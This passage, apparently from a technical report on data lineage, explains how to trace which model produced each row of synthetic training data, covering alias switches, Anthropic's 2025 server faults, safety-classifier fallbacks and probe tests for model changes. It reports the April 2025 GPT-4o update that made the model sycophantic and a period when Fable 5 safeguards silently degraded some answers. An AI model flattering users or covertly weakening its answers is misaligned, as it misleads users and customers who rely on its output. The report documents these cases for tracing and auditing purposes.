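The counts above assume that each switch happened at midnight in the team's own time zone, but Google doesn't give the hour of either switch. Elsewhere in the changelog, it announces a shutdown for "9AM PST", which suggests that its dates follow Pacific time. If so, 21 January ran from 08:00 that day to 08:00 the next in UTC, which many programs use for their logs. A row stamped 03:00 UTC on 22 January might still have come from the old model.

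The switch may also have been gradual. A provider can move some machines or regions before others, so for a while two requests sent at the same moment can reach different models. Neither Google's nor OpenAI's changelog shows how long a move took. An entry's date could also be the day somebody published it rather than the day of the switch.

A simple remedy is to set aside the rows from the day of each switch and the days immediately before and after it. The team can then assign 19,000 rows to the September preview, 115,000 to `gemini-3-flash-preview` and 41,000 to `gemini-3.5-flash`, with 6,000 set aside. Each row set aside has two possible sources, and the team should remove it if either proves compromised. If `gemini-3-flash-preview` had a fault, the team would therefore remove 121,000 rows. The one-day margin is a judgment, and a team with much larger daily volumes might look for better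 evidence before discarding so many rows. Storing exact times would help with the time zone but could not establish which model answered during a gradual switch.

### When a notice is missing

A missing notice does more damage than a vague one because it leaves no visible gap in the table. The previous entry appears to still apply, so every row generated after the unannounced move is matched to the wrong model. Even a detailed changelog can have omissions. Google's entry for 25 September 2025 lists the new preview models but not the creation of `gemini-flash-latest`, which appears only in the launch post. Google's changelog is also inconsistent about when `gemini-1.5-flash-latest` moved to `gemini-1.5-flash-002`, listing the move once in September 2024 and again in November.

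Another risk is applying a notice to a service it doesn't cover. *Gemini-flash-latest on Vertex AI*, another thread on Google's forum, describes customers who could find no way to look up the alias's target on that service, and each response only repeated the alias. They sent seven prompts to the alias and to two known models, with the randomness setting at zero, and checked whether the answers matched exactly. The alias matched `gemini-2.5-flash` on five prompts and `gemini-3-flash-preview`, its announced target on the Gemini API, on four. The customers concluded that the alias pointed to neither model.

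That conclusion is stronger than the test allows. The thread doesn't show how often the alias gave the same answer twice, and the same model can give slightly different answers even at that setting. The customers also didn't test the September preview, which the alias first pointed to, so Vertex AI may have switched late. But they were right to ask Google whether the changelog's dates apply to Vertex AI at all. Until a provider answers that question, the team should not use one service's dates for the other.

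For `gemini-flash-latest`, the evidence is much weaker after June. Google released Gemini 3.6 Flash on 21 July, 3.7 Flash on 13 August and 3.8 Flash on 2 September, but its changelog doesn't mention the alias in connection with any of them. Suppose the team had continued at the same pace from July to the end of September, adding 92,000 rows. If the alias followed Google's rule and moved on each release day, 20,000 of those rows came from 3.5 Flash, 23,000 from 3.6, 20,000 from 3.7 and 29,000 from 3.8. If the changelog is complete, the alias didn't move and all 92,000 came from 3.5 Flash.

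The table should then list every model the alias could have pointed to. From 21 July the target is "3.5 or 3.6 Flash", and each later release adds another possibility, because the alias has lagged behind a release before. If 3.7 Flash turned out to be compromised, the team would have to treat all 49,000 rows from 13 August on as suspect. If the team could confirm from its bills that the alias moved on each release day, only 20,000 rows would be suspect.

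## Changes that happen under an unchanged model name

A team that has matched every row to the right model still hasn't identified everything that shaped the answers. The provider can change any step in how it handles a request without changing the model's name. A router sends the request to a group of machines, and a safety classifier (a program that looks for restricted subjects) may check it. The server adds its own instructions and converts any image into numbers the model can process. The chips then calculate a probability for each possible next token, and sampling code picks one.

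### What providers promise to keep fixed

Anthropic promises not to update "the weights or configuration" behind a model ID. The promise doesn't cover the router, safety classifiers or sampling logic, though Anthropic expects changes to these to cause only "minor differences". It tells customers that if a stable model ID starts to behave unexpectedly, an update to this infrastructure is the most likely cause.

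OpenAI announces some of these changes in its changelog. On 3 February 2026, it reported that it had made GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2-Codex about 40% faster by optimizing the software that runs them, without changing the weights. It didn't say whether the answers had changed. They could have changed because computers round as they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. If two tokens are almost equally likely, that difference can change which one the model writes, and therefore the tokens that follow. A team could still treat the rows from before and after 3 February as coming from one teacher, unless the new software turned out to have a fault.

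The image encoder, which converts pictures into numbers for the model, can also change. On 13 March 2026, eight days after releasing GPT-5.4, OpenAI fixed what it called a small bug in that model's image encoder. It said quality might improve for some uses and that customers didn't need to do anything. That advice suits customers who only care about future answers, but a team that captioned photographs with GPT-5.4 before and after the fix would have captions from both the faulty and the fixed encoder under the same model name.

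A provider can also change what a customer's own settings do. Until 9 January 2026, OpenAI's image model `gpt-image-1.5` wrongly used high fidelity for edits even when the customer had asked for low, so a lineage record that stored the customer's setting would have been wrong for those images. On 30 July 2026, OpenAI replaced its "priority" service with a faster one and automatically moved requests still marked "priority" to it, with no change to the model name or setting in the customer's program.

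### Three faults in Claude's servers

In August and September 2025, three faults made some of Claude's answers worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes all three to infrastructure and gives dates for each.

| Fault | Models affected | Dates on Anthropic's own API | Other services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | 5 August to 4–16 September, as the fix rolled out | At most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and under 0.0004% on Vertex AI |
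| Corrupted tokens | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 | 25 to 28 August | None |
| Corrupted tokens | Sonnet 4 | 25 August to 2 September | None |
| Errors in choosing likely tokens | Haiku 3.5 | 25 or 26 August to 4 September | None |
| Errors in choosing likely tokens | Opus 3 (probable) | 25 or 26 August to 12 September | None |

The routing fault sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for an upcoming version that could read much longer texts. At first it affected 0.8% of requests. A routine load-balancing change by Anthropic on 29 August increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. The router also tended to keep a conversation on the same server, so poor answers clustered in particular conversations.

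Suppose a team generated 10,000 rows a day with Sonnet 4 from 5 to 28 August. If 0.8% of its requests were misrouted, about 1,920 of its 240,000 rows came from the wrong servers. Anthropic published dates and percentages but gave customers no way to identify the affected requests, so the team would have to either keep all the rows or discard them all.

The corrupted tokens came from servers with TPUs, Google's AI chips. After a configuration mistake, these servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely fit, such as Thai or Chinese characters in an English answer or obvious syntax errors in code. A team could find many of the affected rows by searching for these errors. Anthropic also runs Claude on Nvidia and Amazon chips and aims for the same quality on all three, but a team can't tell from the model name which kind of chip produced a row.

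The errors in choosing tokens began with a mismatch in numerical precision. Anthropic's servers calculate probabilities in bf16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. The TPU's compiler, which translates Anthropic's code into instructions for the chip, had converted some steps to a more precise 32-bit format. For example, 0.400 and 0.401 round to the same number in bf16 but remain different in 32 bits. Two steps could therefore identify different tokens as the most likely, and the most likely token was sometimes excluded from the choice.

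Anthropic had noticed this symptom in December 2024 and added a workaround. In late August 2025, it rewrote the sampling code to remove the cause and dropped the workaround, which had been hiding another bug. This bug made a fast, approximate method for finding the most likely tokens sometimes return completely wrong ones. The failures depended on how many requests the chip processed together and which operations ran just before. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, so a team couldn't have identified the bad rows by resending its old prompts.

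Anthropic then switched to an exact method and moved more steps to 32-bit precision. It notes that this can slightly change which rarely chosen tokens remain possible. The repair therefore created a new configuration rather than simply restoring the old one.

Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic didn't start investigating until late that month. Its tests had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. *Model output quality* (2025), on Anthropic's public status page, didn't list Opus 3 as affected until 12 September. A team that had checked its dataset against the notices a day earlier would have wrongly cleared its Opus 3 rows.

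### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The April 2025 update that made GPT-4o too agreeable changed both the model's weights and the system around it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update applied to "GPT-4o in ChatGPT", which had received five major updates under the same name since May 2024. OpenAI expected the change to be subtle and didn't announce it in advance.

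Rows collected from ChatGPT between 24 and 29 April come from several configurations. OpenAI began rolling out the new weights on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Late on Sunday, it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, so the same weights then ran with different instructions. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The Decoder (2025) reported that free users got the earlier version back before paying users did, so for part of Tuesday the model version depended on the type of account.

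The starting date is also uncertain. OpenAI had already tried the update on a small number of users in an A/B test, in which different users get different versions at the same time, but it didn't give the test's dates. Anthropic also deploys changes to small groups first. A dataset can therefore contain affected rows from before the announced date of a change.

OpenAI's account of the update doesn't mention the API, and nothing in it suggests that dated snapshots such as `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` changed. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, also describes ChatGPT's version as a custom GPT-4o model. It is unclear from OpenAI's account whether `chatgpt-4o-latest`, an API alias meant to follow the version in ChatGPT, changed during those few days. A careful team would treat rows with that name from 24 to 29 April as suspect and keep those from the dated snapshots.

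Later incidents with other chatbots have left the same uncertainty. In late December 2025, reports emerged that xAI's Grok could generate sexualized images of minors, and the European Commission opened proceedings. Ristea and Mavroudis note that it remains unclear which version of Grok produced the images and which one xAI deployed as a fix.

### When another model answers a flagged request

When a safety classifier flags a request, a provider can send it to a less capable model. The customer's program still names the requested model, but a different one writes the answer. Whether the response shows this depends on the provider and the product.

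In February 2026, OpenAI began sending some traffic for GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, to GPT-5.2 when automated monitors detected possible hacking. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* says that the API request logs show which model answered. OpenAI first added an on-screen notice to a test version of its command-line program and promised it for other programs within days. In *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), a user who had seen no warning posted a log from a session with the newer model, in which the model name in the response was `gpt-5.2-2025-12-11`. Nobody has independently verified the post, but it fits OpenAI's description.

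OpenAI also wrote that it planned to move from checking whole accounts to checking single requests. This implies that, at first, an account flagged for security work could lose access to GPT-5.3-Codex for unrelated tasks too. A team that found GPT-5.2 in its logs would have to check every row generated through that account, including those unrelated to security.

Other safeguards make it less difficult to identify the teacher. When OpenAI temporarily revokes access to certain models over suspicious activity, it returns an error, which adds no row to the dataset. For some GPT-5.6 requests that need extra checks, OpenAI lets the user wait or retry with a faster model that may be less capable. A user who chooses the faster model knows that the model has changed, but a dataset later built from saved conversations may not show it.

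On Anthropic's API, a flagged request normally ends in a refusal. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, customers can have another Claude model answer instead by setting the `fallbacks` option. They can name up to three models or let Anthropic choose one based on the type of request. Anthropic can change its choice over time, so the customer's setting alone doesn't identify the model that answered.

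Some of the classifiers cover work that a team generating training data might well do. One flags requests for help developing competing AI models and can also flag harmless machine learning work. Another flags requests for the model to reproduce its internal reasoning in the answer, which a team might make when training a student model to solve problems step by step. Anthropic recommends no fallback model for those requests, so the refusal stands unless the customer has specified one.

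When a fallback model answers, the response names it and normally includes a block marking the change. Three details can still mislead a program that saves the answers:

- If the program receives the answer as a stream and the classifier stops the first model partway, the fallback model continues from the text already written. One row then contains text from two models, and the opening message names only the model the customer requested.
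- If the program doesn't use streaming, the API removes the unfinished text, and the fallback model answers from the beginning. The row then has text from only one model.
- After a fallback, the API may send later requests in the same conversation straight to the fallback model for about an hour. These responses have no block marking a change, because no model declined them. The response's model field and its list of attempts still show which model answered.

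The default is different in the Claude apps and in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, where Anthropic switches models on flagged messages unless the user turns this off. A team that collects training rows from Claude Code sessions may therefore have answers from a fallback model without having asked for them.

Fallback can affect most of a dataset if the dataset is mostly about a restricted subject. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 performs about as well on cybersecurity tasks as the older Opus 4.8, because its classifiers pass such tasks to that model. A set of security exercises labelled "Fable 5" could therefore contain mostly Opus 4.8 answers. Two names can also refer to the same weights, as with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which differ only in their safeguards. If those weights proved to be compromised, the team would need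 to search for both names.

### Safeguards that the response did not reveal

Fable 5 briefly had safeguards that changed its answers without any sign in the response. When Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026, these safeguards applied to requests about developing frontier language models, such as building systems for large-scale training. Willison (2026) quotes the original system card, which said that the safeguards wouldn't be visible to the user and that Fable 5 wouldn't fall back to another model.

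Anthropic said it would make such answers less useful with methods like changing the prompt, adding steering vectors or using parameter-efficient fine-tuning. A steering vector is a set of numbers that the server adds to the model's internal activity to shift its behavior. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning usually trains a small adapter. If Anthropic used one, those answers came from different weights than the other answers under the same name.

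According to thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the system card estimated that the safeguards would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. The effect on most datasets was probably negligible, but if those few organizations sent an average amount of traffic each, the safeguards would have affected roughly 30% of their requests. A team generating examples about training language models could have been among those organizations.

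After protests from researchers, Anthropic apologized and told Fortune (2026) that it would make the safeguards visible. In a statement quoted in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), Anthropic explained that it had hidden them because it could target hidden safeguards more narrowly and release them sooner, with few false alarms. People can probe visible safeguards, so those have to be robust, which takes time. The hidden version was much worse for anyone buying training data, because a deliberately weakened answer looks like a normal row in the dataset, while a visible refusal leaves a gap.

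Flagged requests now fall back to Opus 4.8 or end in a refusal with a stated reason. Anthropic said the change would begin that week but didn't give an hour, so a team with Fable 5 rows on this subject from 9 June onward can't tell exactly when the hidden safeguards stopped.

### How often the backend label changes

Some OpenAI API responses include `system_fingerprint`, a short label that OpenAI describes as identifying the backend configuration that handled the request. OpenAI advises developers to treat a new value as a sign that the system has changed. Ristea and Mavroudis tested whether this label could serve as a stable reference.

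From 11 March to 10 May 2026, the researchers sent the same prompt to six OpenAI model names in batches of 100 requests. They used one account, one network address, a temperature of 0 (which makes the model favor its most likely token) and a fixed seed (a number that makes random choices more repeatable). Any variation in the label therefore came from OpenAI. They collected 11,600 values of the label for each name, 69,600 in all.

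| Model name | Share of the most common value | Different values |
|---|---|---|
| `gpt-4o-2024-05-13` | 18.8% | 37 |
| `gpt-4o-2024-11-20` | 14.8% | 77 |
| `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` | 10.2% | 129 |
| `gpt-4o` | 10.4% | 137 |
| `gpt-4.1-2025-04-14` | 8.4% | 163 |
| `gpt-4.1` | 7.2% | 223 |

Labels were somewhat more consistent for dated names than for aliases, but no dated name came close to having a single label. Even for `gpt-4o-2024-05-13`, the chance that two responses picked at random had the same label was below 19%. Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that the label can't serve as a stable reference, even for dated snapshots.

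The values did help distinguish snapshots, however. Of the 129 found under `gpt-4o-2024-08-06`, 121 (94%) also appeared under the alias `gpt-4o`, which fits OpenAI's statement that the alias pointed to that snapshot. The values for the alias `gpt-4.1` and its dated snapshot overlapped in the same way. Names for different snapshots never shared a value. Someone with enough values from the dated names could probably have worked out which snapshot an alias pointed to, even though no single value identified the snapshot's whole configuration.

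Ristea and Mavroudis report the labels but not whether the answers to their fixed prompt differed, so their study can't show how much the answers changed. A new label might mean a major change or a trivial difference between two servers, and OpenAI hasn't published exactly what the label covers. The study was also limited to older models from one provider.

OpenAI has also marked the label as deprecated, meaning that developers should stop relying on it, and left it out of the newer Responses API. GPT-6 Astra requires that API for tool calls, which are requests for another program to do something. A team generating examples of tool use with Astra therefore gets no label.

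### Are the differences minor?

Anthropic's description of these differences as minor is plausible for most updates, since providers change their servers constantly and most customers never notice. Ristea and Mavroudis object that a dated name fixes the name but not the configuration behind it. Chen, Zaharia and Zou raised a similar concern in 2023 in *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?*, when providers offered less documentation about their model names.

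How much these changes matter for tracing a compromised teacher depends on the fault. If an attacker poisoned the weights, Anthropic's promise is enough, provided that the company keeps it and no fallback model answered. The promise doesn't help with a server fault, because good and bad rows have the same model name.

Providers also can't easily tell at the time whether an update is minor. Anthropic's routing fault became much worse after a routine traffic change, and its token-selection fault came from an attempt to improve the sampling code. Anthropic took weeks to connect either fault to the complaints. So the fact that a provider expected an update to be harmless is only weak evidence that it didn't affect the rows generated just after it.

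Treating every configuration as a separate teacher would divide the data too finely. A team that did this with the `gpt-4.1` labels would have 223 teachers in two months and no reason to prefer one to another. The labels would help only if OpenAI used them to identify faults, and none of its notices about the changes above did so. OpenAI and Anthropic described the faults by model, date, service and type of input, so a team can match its rows to a notice only if it stored those details.

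## What to record with each generated row

Along with the generated text, an API response includes a model name, an identifier and some details of how the provider handled the request. A program that saves only the text loses this information. According to OpenAI's *Get a model response*, customers can retrieve a stored response later, but they need its ID.

A lineage record should keep what the team sent separate from what the provider returned, because the two can differ. The table lists the fields worth storing.

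| Field | What it can establish | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Model name requested | What the team asked for | Which model answered |
| Model name returned | A redirect or fallback, if the provider reports it | A change to the serving configuration under the same name |
| Provider and region | Which company's notices apply | Which group of machines answered |
| Times sent and received, in UTC | Whether the row falls within the dates of a switch or fault | Which model answered during a gradual switch |
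| Request ID | Which entry in the provider's logs matches the row | Anything, if the provider has deleted the log or won't search it |
| Service tier | Which class of service handled the request | Whether two tiers run the same software |
| Fallback flag | Whether another model wrote some or all of the answer | Whether a hidden safeguard altered the answer |
| Digest of the system prompt | Whether two rows had the same instructions | What the provider added to them |
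| Sampling and reasoning settings | How the team configured the request | Settings that the provider changed |
| Client and gateway version | Whether the request passed through software with a known bug | What a gateway run by another company did to the request |
| Digest of the output | Whether the text has changed since the team saved it | Which model wrote it |

A team that can add only two fields to the usual model name should record the time and the model name the API returned, because most of the fault notices described above gave a model and a range of dates.

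### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google return

The three providers return different details. In the table, "none" means that the provider's sample response or list of fields doesn't include one.

| Detail | OpenAI (Responses API) | Anthropic (Messages API) | Google (Vertex AI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model name | `model` | `model` | `modelVersion` |
| Identifier | `id`, and `x-request-id` in the header | `id` | `responseId` |
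| Time | `created_at`, `completed_at` | None | `createTime` |
| Region | None | `inference_geo` | None |
| Service tier | `service_tier` | `service_tier` | `trafficType` |
| Fallback | None | `fallback` block, `usage.iterations` | None |
| Settings used | Temperature, reasoning mode and others | None | None |

**Returned names** vary in how precisely they identify the model. Anthropic's `model` field identifies the model that produced the answer. OpenAI's may contain a dated name, such as the `gpt-5.2-2025-12-11` in a user's log from a GPT-5.3-Codex session, but the sample response for GPT-6 Astra has only `gpt-6-astra`. Google Cloud's *GenerateContentResponse* defines `modelVersion` as the version that generated the response. However, some Vertex AI customers who called `gemini-flash-latest` got that alias back. A team can send one request before a long run to find out which kind of name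 it will get.

For Claude models, the team should also save `usage.iterations`, a list of every attempt and the model that made it. Anthropic labels the model that finally answered as a `fallback_message` in this list, even when the response has no block indicating a change of model.

**Times** also have different meanings. OpenAI returns the time it created the response, to the second, while Google returns the time the request reached its server. Firebase, another Google service for calling Gemini, lists no time. The team should therefore save the time on its own clock when it sends the request and when the answer arrives.

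**Request IDs** are useful only if the provider can find them in its logs. OpenAI's *API Overview* recommends saving them. Customers can also attach their own identifier, which OpenAI logs. It must be unique to each request, so a team could use the row number with a suffix for each attempt. The `openai-version` header is no substitute because it gives the API version, currently `2020-10-01`, not the model version.

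A reseller can break this link to the provider's logs. APIYI, which resells access to models, warns that OpenAI's client library usually finds no request ID in APIYI's responses. APIYI puts its own ID in a different header, and OpenAI probably couldn't match that ID to a request.

**Region and service tier** should come from the response where possible. According to Anthropic's *Messages*, a request that doesn't specify a region uses the default for the customer's workspace. The response then gives the region and tier used, according to Docs.rs' *Struct Usage*, which documents an independent client library. OpenAI also returns the tier it used, which may differ from the one requested. However, it returns `priority` whether the customer requested `priority` or `fast`, so rows from before and after 30 July 2026, when OpenAI replaced the service behind `priority`, could have the same value.

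**Settings** can change during a fallback. Claude Sonnet 5.5 has a thinking option that Sonnet 5 lacks. When a request that uses this option falls back to Sonnet 5, Anthropic turns thinking off, so the answer is generated with different settings from the ones the team sent. Customers can also give each fallback model its own settings.

**Instructions** need a digest for each request, even within one conversation, because OpenAI doesn't carry over earlier instructions when a program continues a conversation by giving the previous response's ID. The team should also store each version of the instructions in full once, because nobody can recover the text from a digest. For programs that add passages from a document search, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends recording the passages, the prompt template, the prompt and the model's configuration.

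### An example record

Suppose a team asked Claude Fable 5 for a security exercise, and a safety classifier flagged the request, so Opus 4.8 answered. The usual record would be:

```
model: claude-fable-5
```

A fuller record, with invented values, might be:

```
model_requested:  claude-fable-5
model_returned:   claude-opus-4-8
provider:         Anthropic API
region:           us
sent_utc:         2026-09-14T22:07:31Z
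received_utc:     2026-09-14T22:07:52Z
response_id:      msg_01EXAMPLE7Q
service_tier:     standard
fallback:         yes (category: cyber)
system_prompt:    sha256:4be1...
settings:         effort high, max_tokens 4096
client:           Anthropic Python library 1.4.0
gateway:          none
output:           sha256:c07a...
```

With only the one-line records, the team would miss this row if Opus 4.8 turned out to be compromised and delete it needlessly if Fable 5 did. A flag without the returned name wouldn't be enough either, because Anthropic's *Fallback credit* lists both Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 as models that can take over from Fable 5.

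### The Japanese speech dataset

The pipeline that Chang and Zhu audited had an exact record of how its recordings were used but not of how they were made. Its first training set contained 221 clips based on 32 hand-written scenarios. A later set included all of those clips and had 313 in total, based on 58 scenarios. Each set had a manifest (a list of its contents) with a fixed version. Two training runs used the same 182 clips from the first set, and the stored outputs of each run matched the 39 clips held back for testing. Anyone who found a bad clip in that set could have checked whether those runs had used it.

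The record held only floating aliases for the generating models and no software versions for the clips, so it couldn't show exactly what had produced them. A fixed manifest couldn't supply the missing details, since it guarantees only that the list of clips hasn't changed. Combining files had also lost information. One merged file omitted the scenarios behind some clips, and a later batch had no record of an automatic check that compared the audio with its transcript.

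Chang and Zhu propose a minimum record for such pipelines. The record includes digests of the content, the source scenario, the rule for selecting items, and the versions of the generator, prompt, code and speech software. It also includes the temperature, whether the item passed the filters, and the training sets and runs that used it.

They also recommend labeling each link between records, for example as "generated-from" or "detected-by", because several models may affect one row. In their pipeline, a model also checked whether the generated speech was faithful to its source. A compromised checking model might determine which rows are kept without writing any of the text, so the record should list every model involved and its role.

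The audit covered one small, private pipeline and didn't test whether the proposed record would let a team find the rows from a compromised model.

### What generation tools save

*How to DP-fy Your Data* (Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey on generating privacy-preserving synthetic data, describes lineage tracking as critical but under-discussed. Synthetic data tools differ in how much lineage they record.

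Greco, Mulepati and colleagues (2026) report in *NeMo Data Designer* that Nvidia's open-source tool of the same name has helped generate about 10 trillion tokens. Its users define a dataset column by column and give each model-written column a "model alias", such as `generator` or `critic`. Unlike a provider's alias, this is a label in the user's own configuration. Another part of the configuration links it to a provider and a model name.

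In one example, the labels `generator` and `critic` both refer to the same model, run at temperatures of 0.9 and 0.1. A user can also point a label to a different service without changing the prompts, so a dataset that records only `generator` doesn't identify the model.

When a user publishes a dataset on Hugging Face through the tool, the upload includes `builder_config.json`, which contains the dataset's design. This includes the model settings, so a reader should be able to find which model name the team requested. Greco and colleagues recommend keeping model versions "where available" and warn that changes at the provider can make it impossible to regenerate the same data, but they don't mention saving the returned name with each row. The tool also converts every provider's responses to a common format, which could remove details such as Anthropic's list of attempts. Users who need those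 details should check that the conversion keeps them.

*DataDreamer* (2024) describes a tool that saves the date and time of each step because models behind an API can change. The tool also saves the model's name and documentation, along with a digest of all the inputs and settings. Two runs with the same digest could still have used different models if an alias was reassigned to another model between runs. The date helps, but it applies to the whole step, which might last for days.

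*CuratorKIT* (2026) comes closer to recording what a team needs to trace a row. Each step adds an entry to the row's history with the step's name, version, UTC time and a digest of the configuration, and the tool never modifies existing entries. Each entry also has space for notes, where a team could put the returned model name and request ID. CuratorKIT also keeps rejected rows and the reason for each rejection, so if a checking model proves faulty, the team can review the rows it wrongly rejected.

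Inspect, a model-testing tool from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), already has a suitable format for recording fallbacks. According to UK AISI's *Fallbacks*, it stores the requested model, the model that answered and the number of requests the fallback model handled. It also records these details when Anthropic sends a later request straight to the fallback model.

### Storing shared values once

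Many of these fields have the same value for every row in a run. Copying a 2,000-character system prompt into a million rows would take up about 2 GB. If the team stores the prompt once in a file describing the run, each row needs only the run's identifier to refer to it.

Whoever receives the dataset also needs that file. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a report on training models from the DeepSeek-V4 family, describes a project in which each stage writes a manifest beside its output and puts a copy in a central registry. Anyone who receives the output then has the manifest even if the registry is unavailable.

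A team can safely record the values it chose, such as the requested name, the prompt and the client version, once per run, as long as it starts a new run whenever it changes one of them. It should store the values the provider returned in every row, even if they look the same. This takes little extra space because common formats such as Parquet compress repeated values well.

Recording one returned model name for every row in a run can mislabel some rows if the alias moves partway through. Suppose a team started a five-day run through `gemini-flash-latest` on 19 January 2026 and saved the model name from only the first response. Google moved the alias on 21 January, so that name would be wrong for about three fifths of the rows.

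Pausing a run can have the same effect. Greco and colleagues explain that Data Designer can resume an interrupted run from saved groups of rows after checking that the configuration is compatible. If the alias has moved to a different model during the pause, the configuration is unchanged, so the check would pass. The finished dataset could then contain rows from two models, written weeks apart, under one description.

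**Retries** can reach a different service from the first attempt. In LiteLLM, a gateway that gives many providers a common interface, the name `claude-fable-5-1` can lead to either Anthropic's API or Amazon Bedrock in a chosen region. If a team sets its gateway to try Bedrock after an error at Anthropic, recording one provider for the whole run would mislabel any rows that Bedrock generated. Each row's record should give the route and time of the attempt that succeeded.

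When a model's answer doesn't fit the required format, Data Designer can ask for a correction in the same conversation, so the failed attempt can shape the final answer. If the alias switched to a different model between the two requests, the second model would be revising the first one's text. In that case, the team should record both attempts.

Some programs **cache** answers and reuse them when a prompt repeats. If the program stamps a reused answer with the current time, a row that one model wrote in January may appear to come from its successor in June. To avoid this, the program should cache the original record with the answer and copy both into the dataset. Two rows with the same response ID are a sign of a reused answer. The `cached_tokens` count in OpenAI's responses refers to reused processing of the prompt. The model still writes a new answer, so the count doesn't indicate a reused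 one.

Batch jobs let a team submit many requests together and collect the answers later. Anthropic doesn't guarantee that results come back in request order, so a program has to match them by the `custom_id` it gave each request. Matching by position could attach one row's prompt and settings to another row's answer.

Anthropic rejects the `fallbacks` option in batch requests, and UK AISI notes that Inspect ignores its own fallback setting in batch mode and gives a warning. A run file that lists fallback as turned on would therefore be misleading for batch rows. If the team resends refused requests individually, the new answers may come from another model and need their own records. For Claude, the service tier helps to separate batch rows from resent ones, since Docs.rs lists `batch` as one of its values.

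An alias can also switch to a different model while a batch job is waiting, so the team should record when it submitted the job and when the job finished. If the returned name only repeats the alias, any model the alias pointed to between those times could have generated the rows.

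## Testing from its answers whether the model is the one recorded

Much of a lineage record repeats what the provider reported about each call. A team can check part of that report by sending the model fixed questions, called probes, and comparing the answers. The team may want to know whether the model behind a name has changed since last week, or whether an endpoint serves the named model. The second question arises mainly with resellers and with routers such as OpenRouter, which pass each request to one of several hosts.

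To detect a change, the team only needs earlier answers from the same endpoint, even if it doesn't know which model wrote them. To check a name, it needs answers from a source it trusts to run the named model, such as the developer's own API or a copy of the open weights. An endpoint can pass one check and fail the other. For example, if a reseller has served a cheaper model than the one named from the start, its answers will show no change.

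### Comparing answers from two dates

A model can answer the same question differently each time, so the team has to compare how often each answer appears. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) asked models 30 times to name a random number between 1 and 100. Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, Claude Sonnet 5 answered 47 most often, and GPT-4o's answers were spread over 42, 37 and 57.

A two-sample test calculates the p-value, which is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if nothing changed between the two dates. If the p-value is below a chosen level, often 5%, the team concludes that something changed.

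Suppose a model gives its favorite answer to one probe 70% of the time, and an update reduces that to 50%. The starting figure is realistic, since the median share of the most common answer in Bruckner's data was 71%. Let *p*₁ = 0.7, *p*₂ = 0.5, and *p* = 0.6, their average. The number of answers the team needs on each date is

*n* = [1.96 √(2*p*(1 − *p*)) + 0.84 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)² ≈ 93.

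The 1.96 sets the false alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the change.

If the provider sends a tenth of its traffic to the updated model, the favorite answer's share falls from 70% to 68%, and the team needs about 8,400 answers on each date, 90 times as many. Anthropic's routing fault at first affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. Even if the wrong servers had given the favorite answer only 50% of the time, a team would have needed about 1.3 million answers per date to detect the fault. Probes are therefore a poor way to find faults that affect a small share of requests.

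Frequent testing also produces false alarms. A team that tests once a week for 26 weeks at the 5% level has about a 74% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming the tests are independent. Testing at the 0.1% level cuts that chance to under 3% but raises the number of answers needed from 93 to about 203.

### Using log probabilities

The team needs far fewer requests if the API also returns the probabilities behind each answer. APIs that do this give them as logarithms, called log probabilities, usually for only the most likely tokens. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, built a test on them that works as follows:

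1. Send the single letter "x" and ask for one token of output, with the log probabilities of the top 5 to 20 tokens.
2. Repeat this *N* times on each date. *N* was 10 in the main experiments.
3. If a token is missing from one reply's list, fill in the lowest value in that reply, since the true value can't be higher.
4. Average each token's log probability over each date, and take the absolute difference between the two averages. The mean of these differences over all tokens is the test statistic, *S*.
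5. Shuffle the 2*N* replies, split them into two random groups of *N*, and calculate *S* again. Repeat this many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give an *S* at least as large as the real one.

For example, suppose only two tokens appear, with average log probabilities of −0.50 and −1.20 on the first date and −0.53 and −1.10 on the second. The differences are 0.03 and 0.10, so *S* is 0.065. If 3 of 1,000 shuffles give an *S* of at least 0.065, the p-value is 0.003. The shuffling is necessary because log probabilities fluctuate even when the model hasn't changed. One cause is that the server processes each request alongside different requests.

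Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange to measure how small a change the test can detect. They took five open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters and made 58 variants of each, for a total of 290. They altered the models by fine-tuning them on 1 to 512 examples, training a small LoRA adapter, removing some of the weights or adding random noise to them.

The table compares their test with two others. The score is the probability that a method rates an altered model as more changed than the original model tested again, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The cost covers sending each method's prompts hourly for a year at GPT-4.1 prices.

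| Method | Score | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing (sampled text) | 0.670 | $146 |

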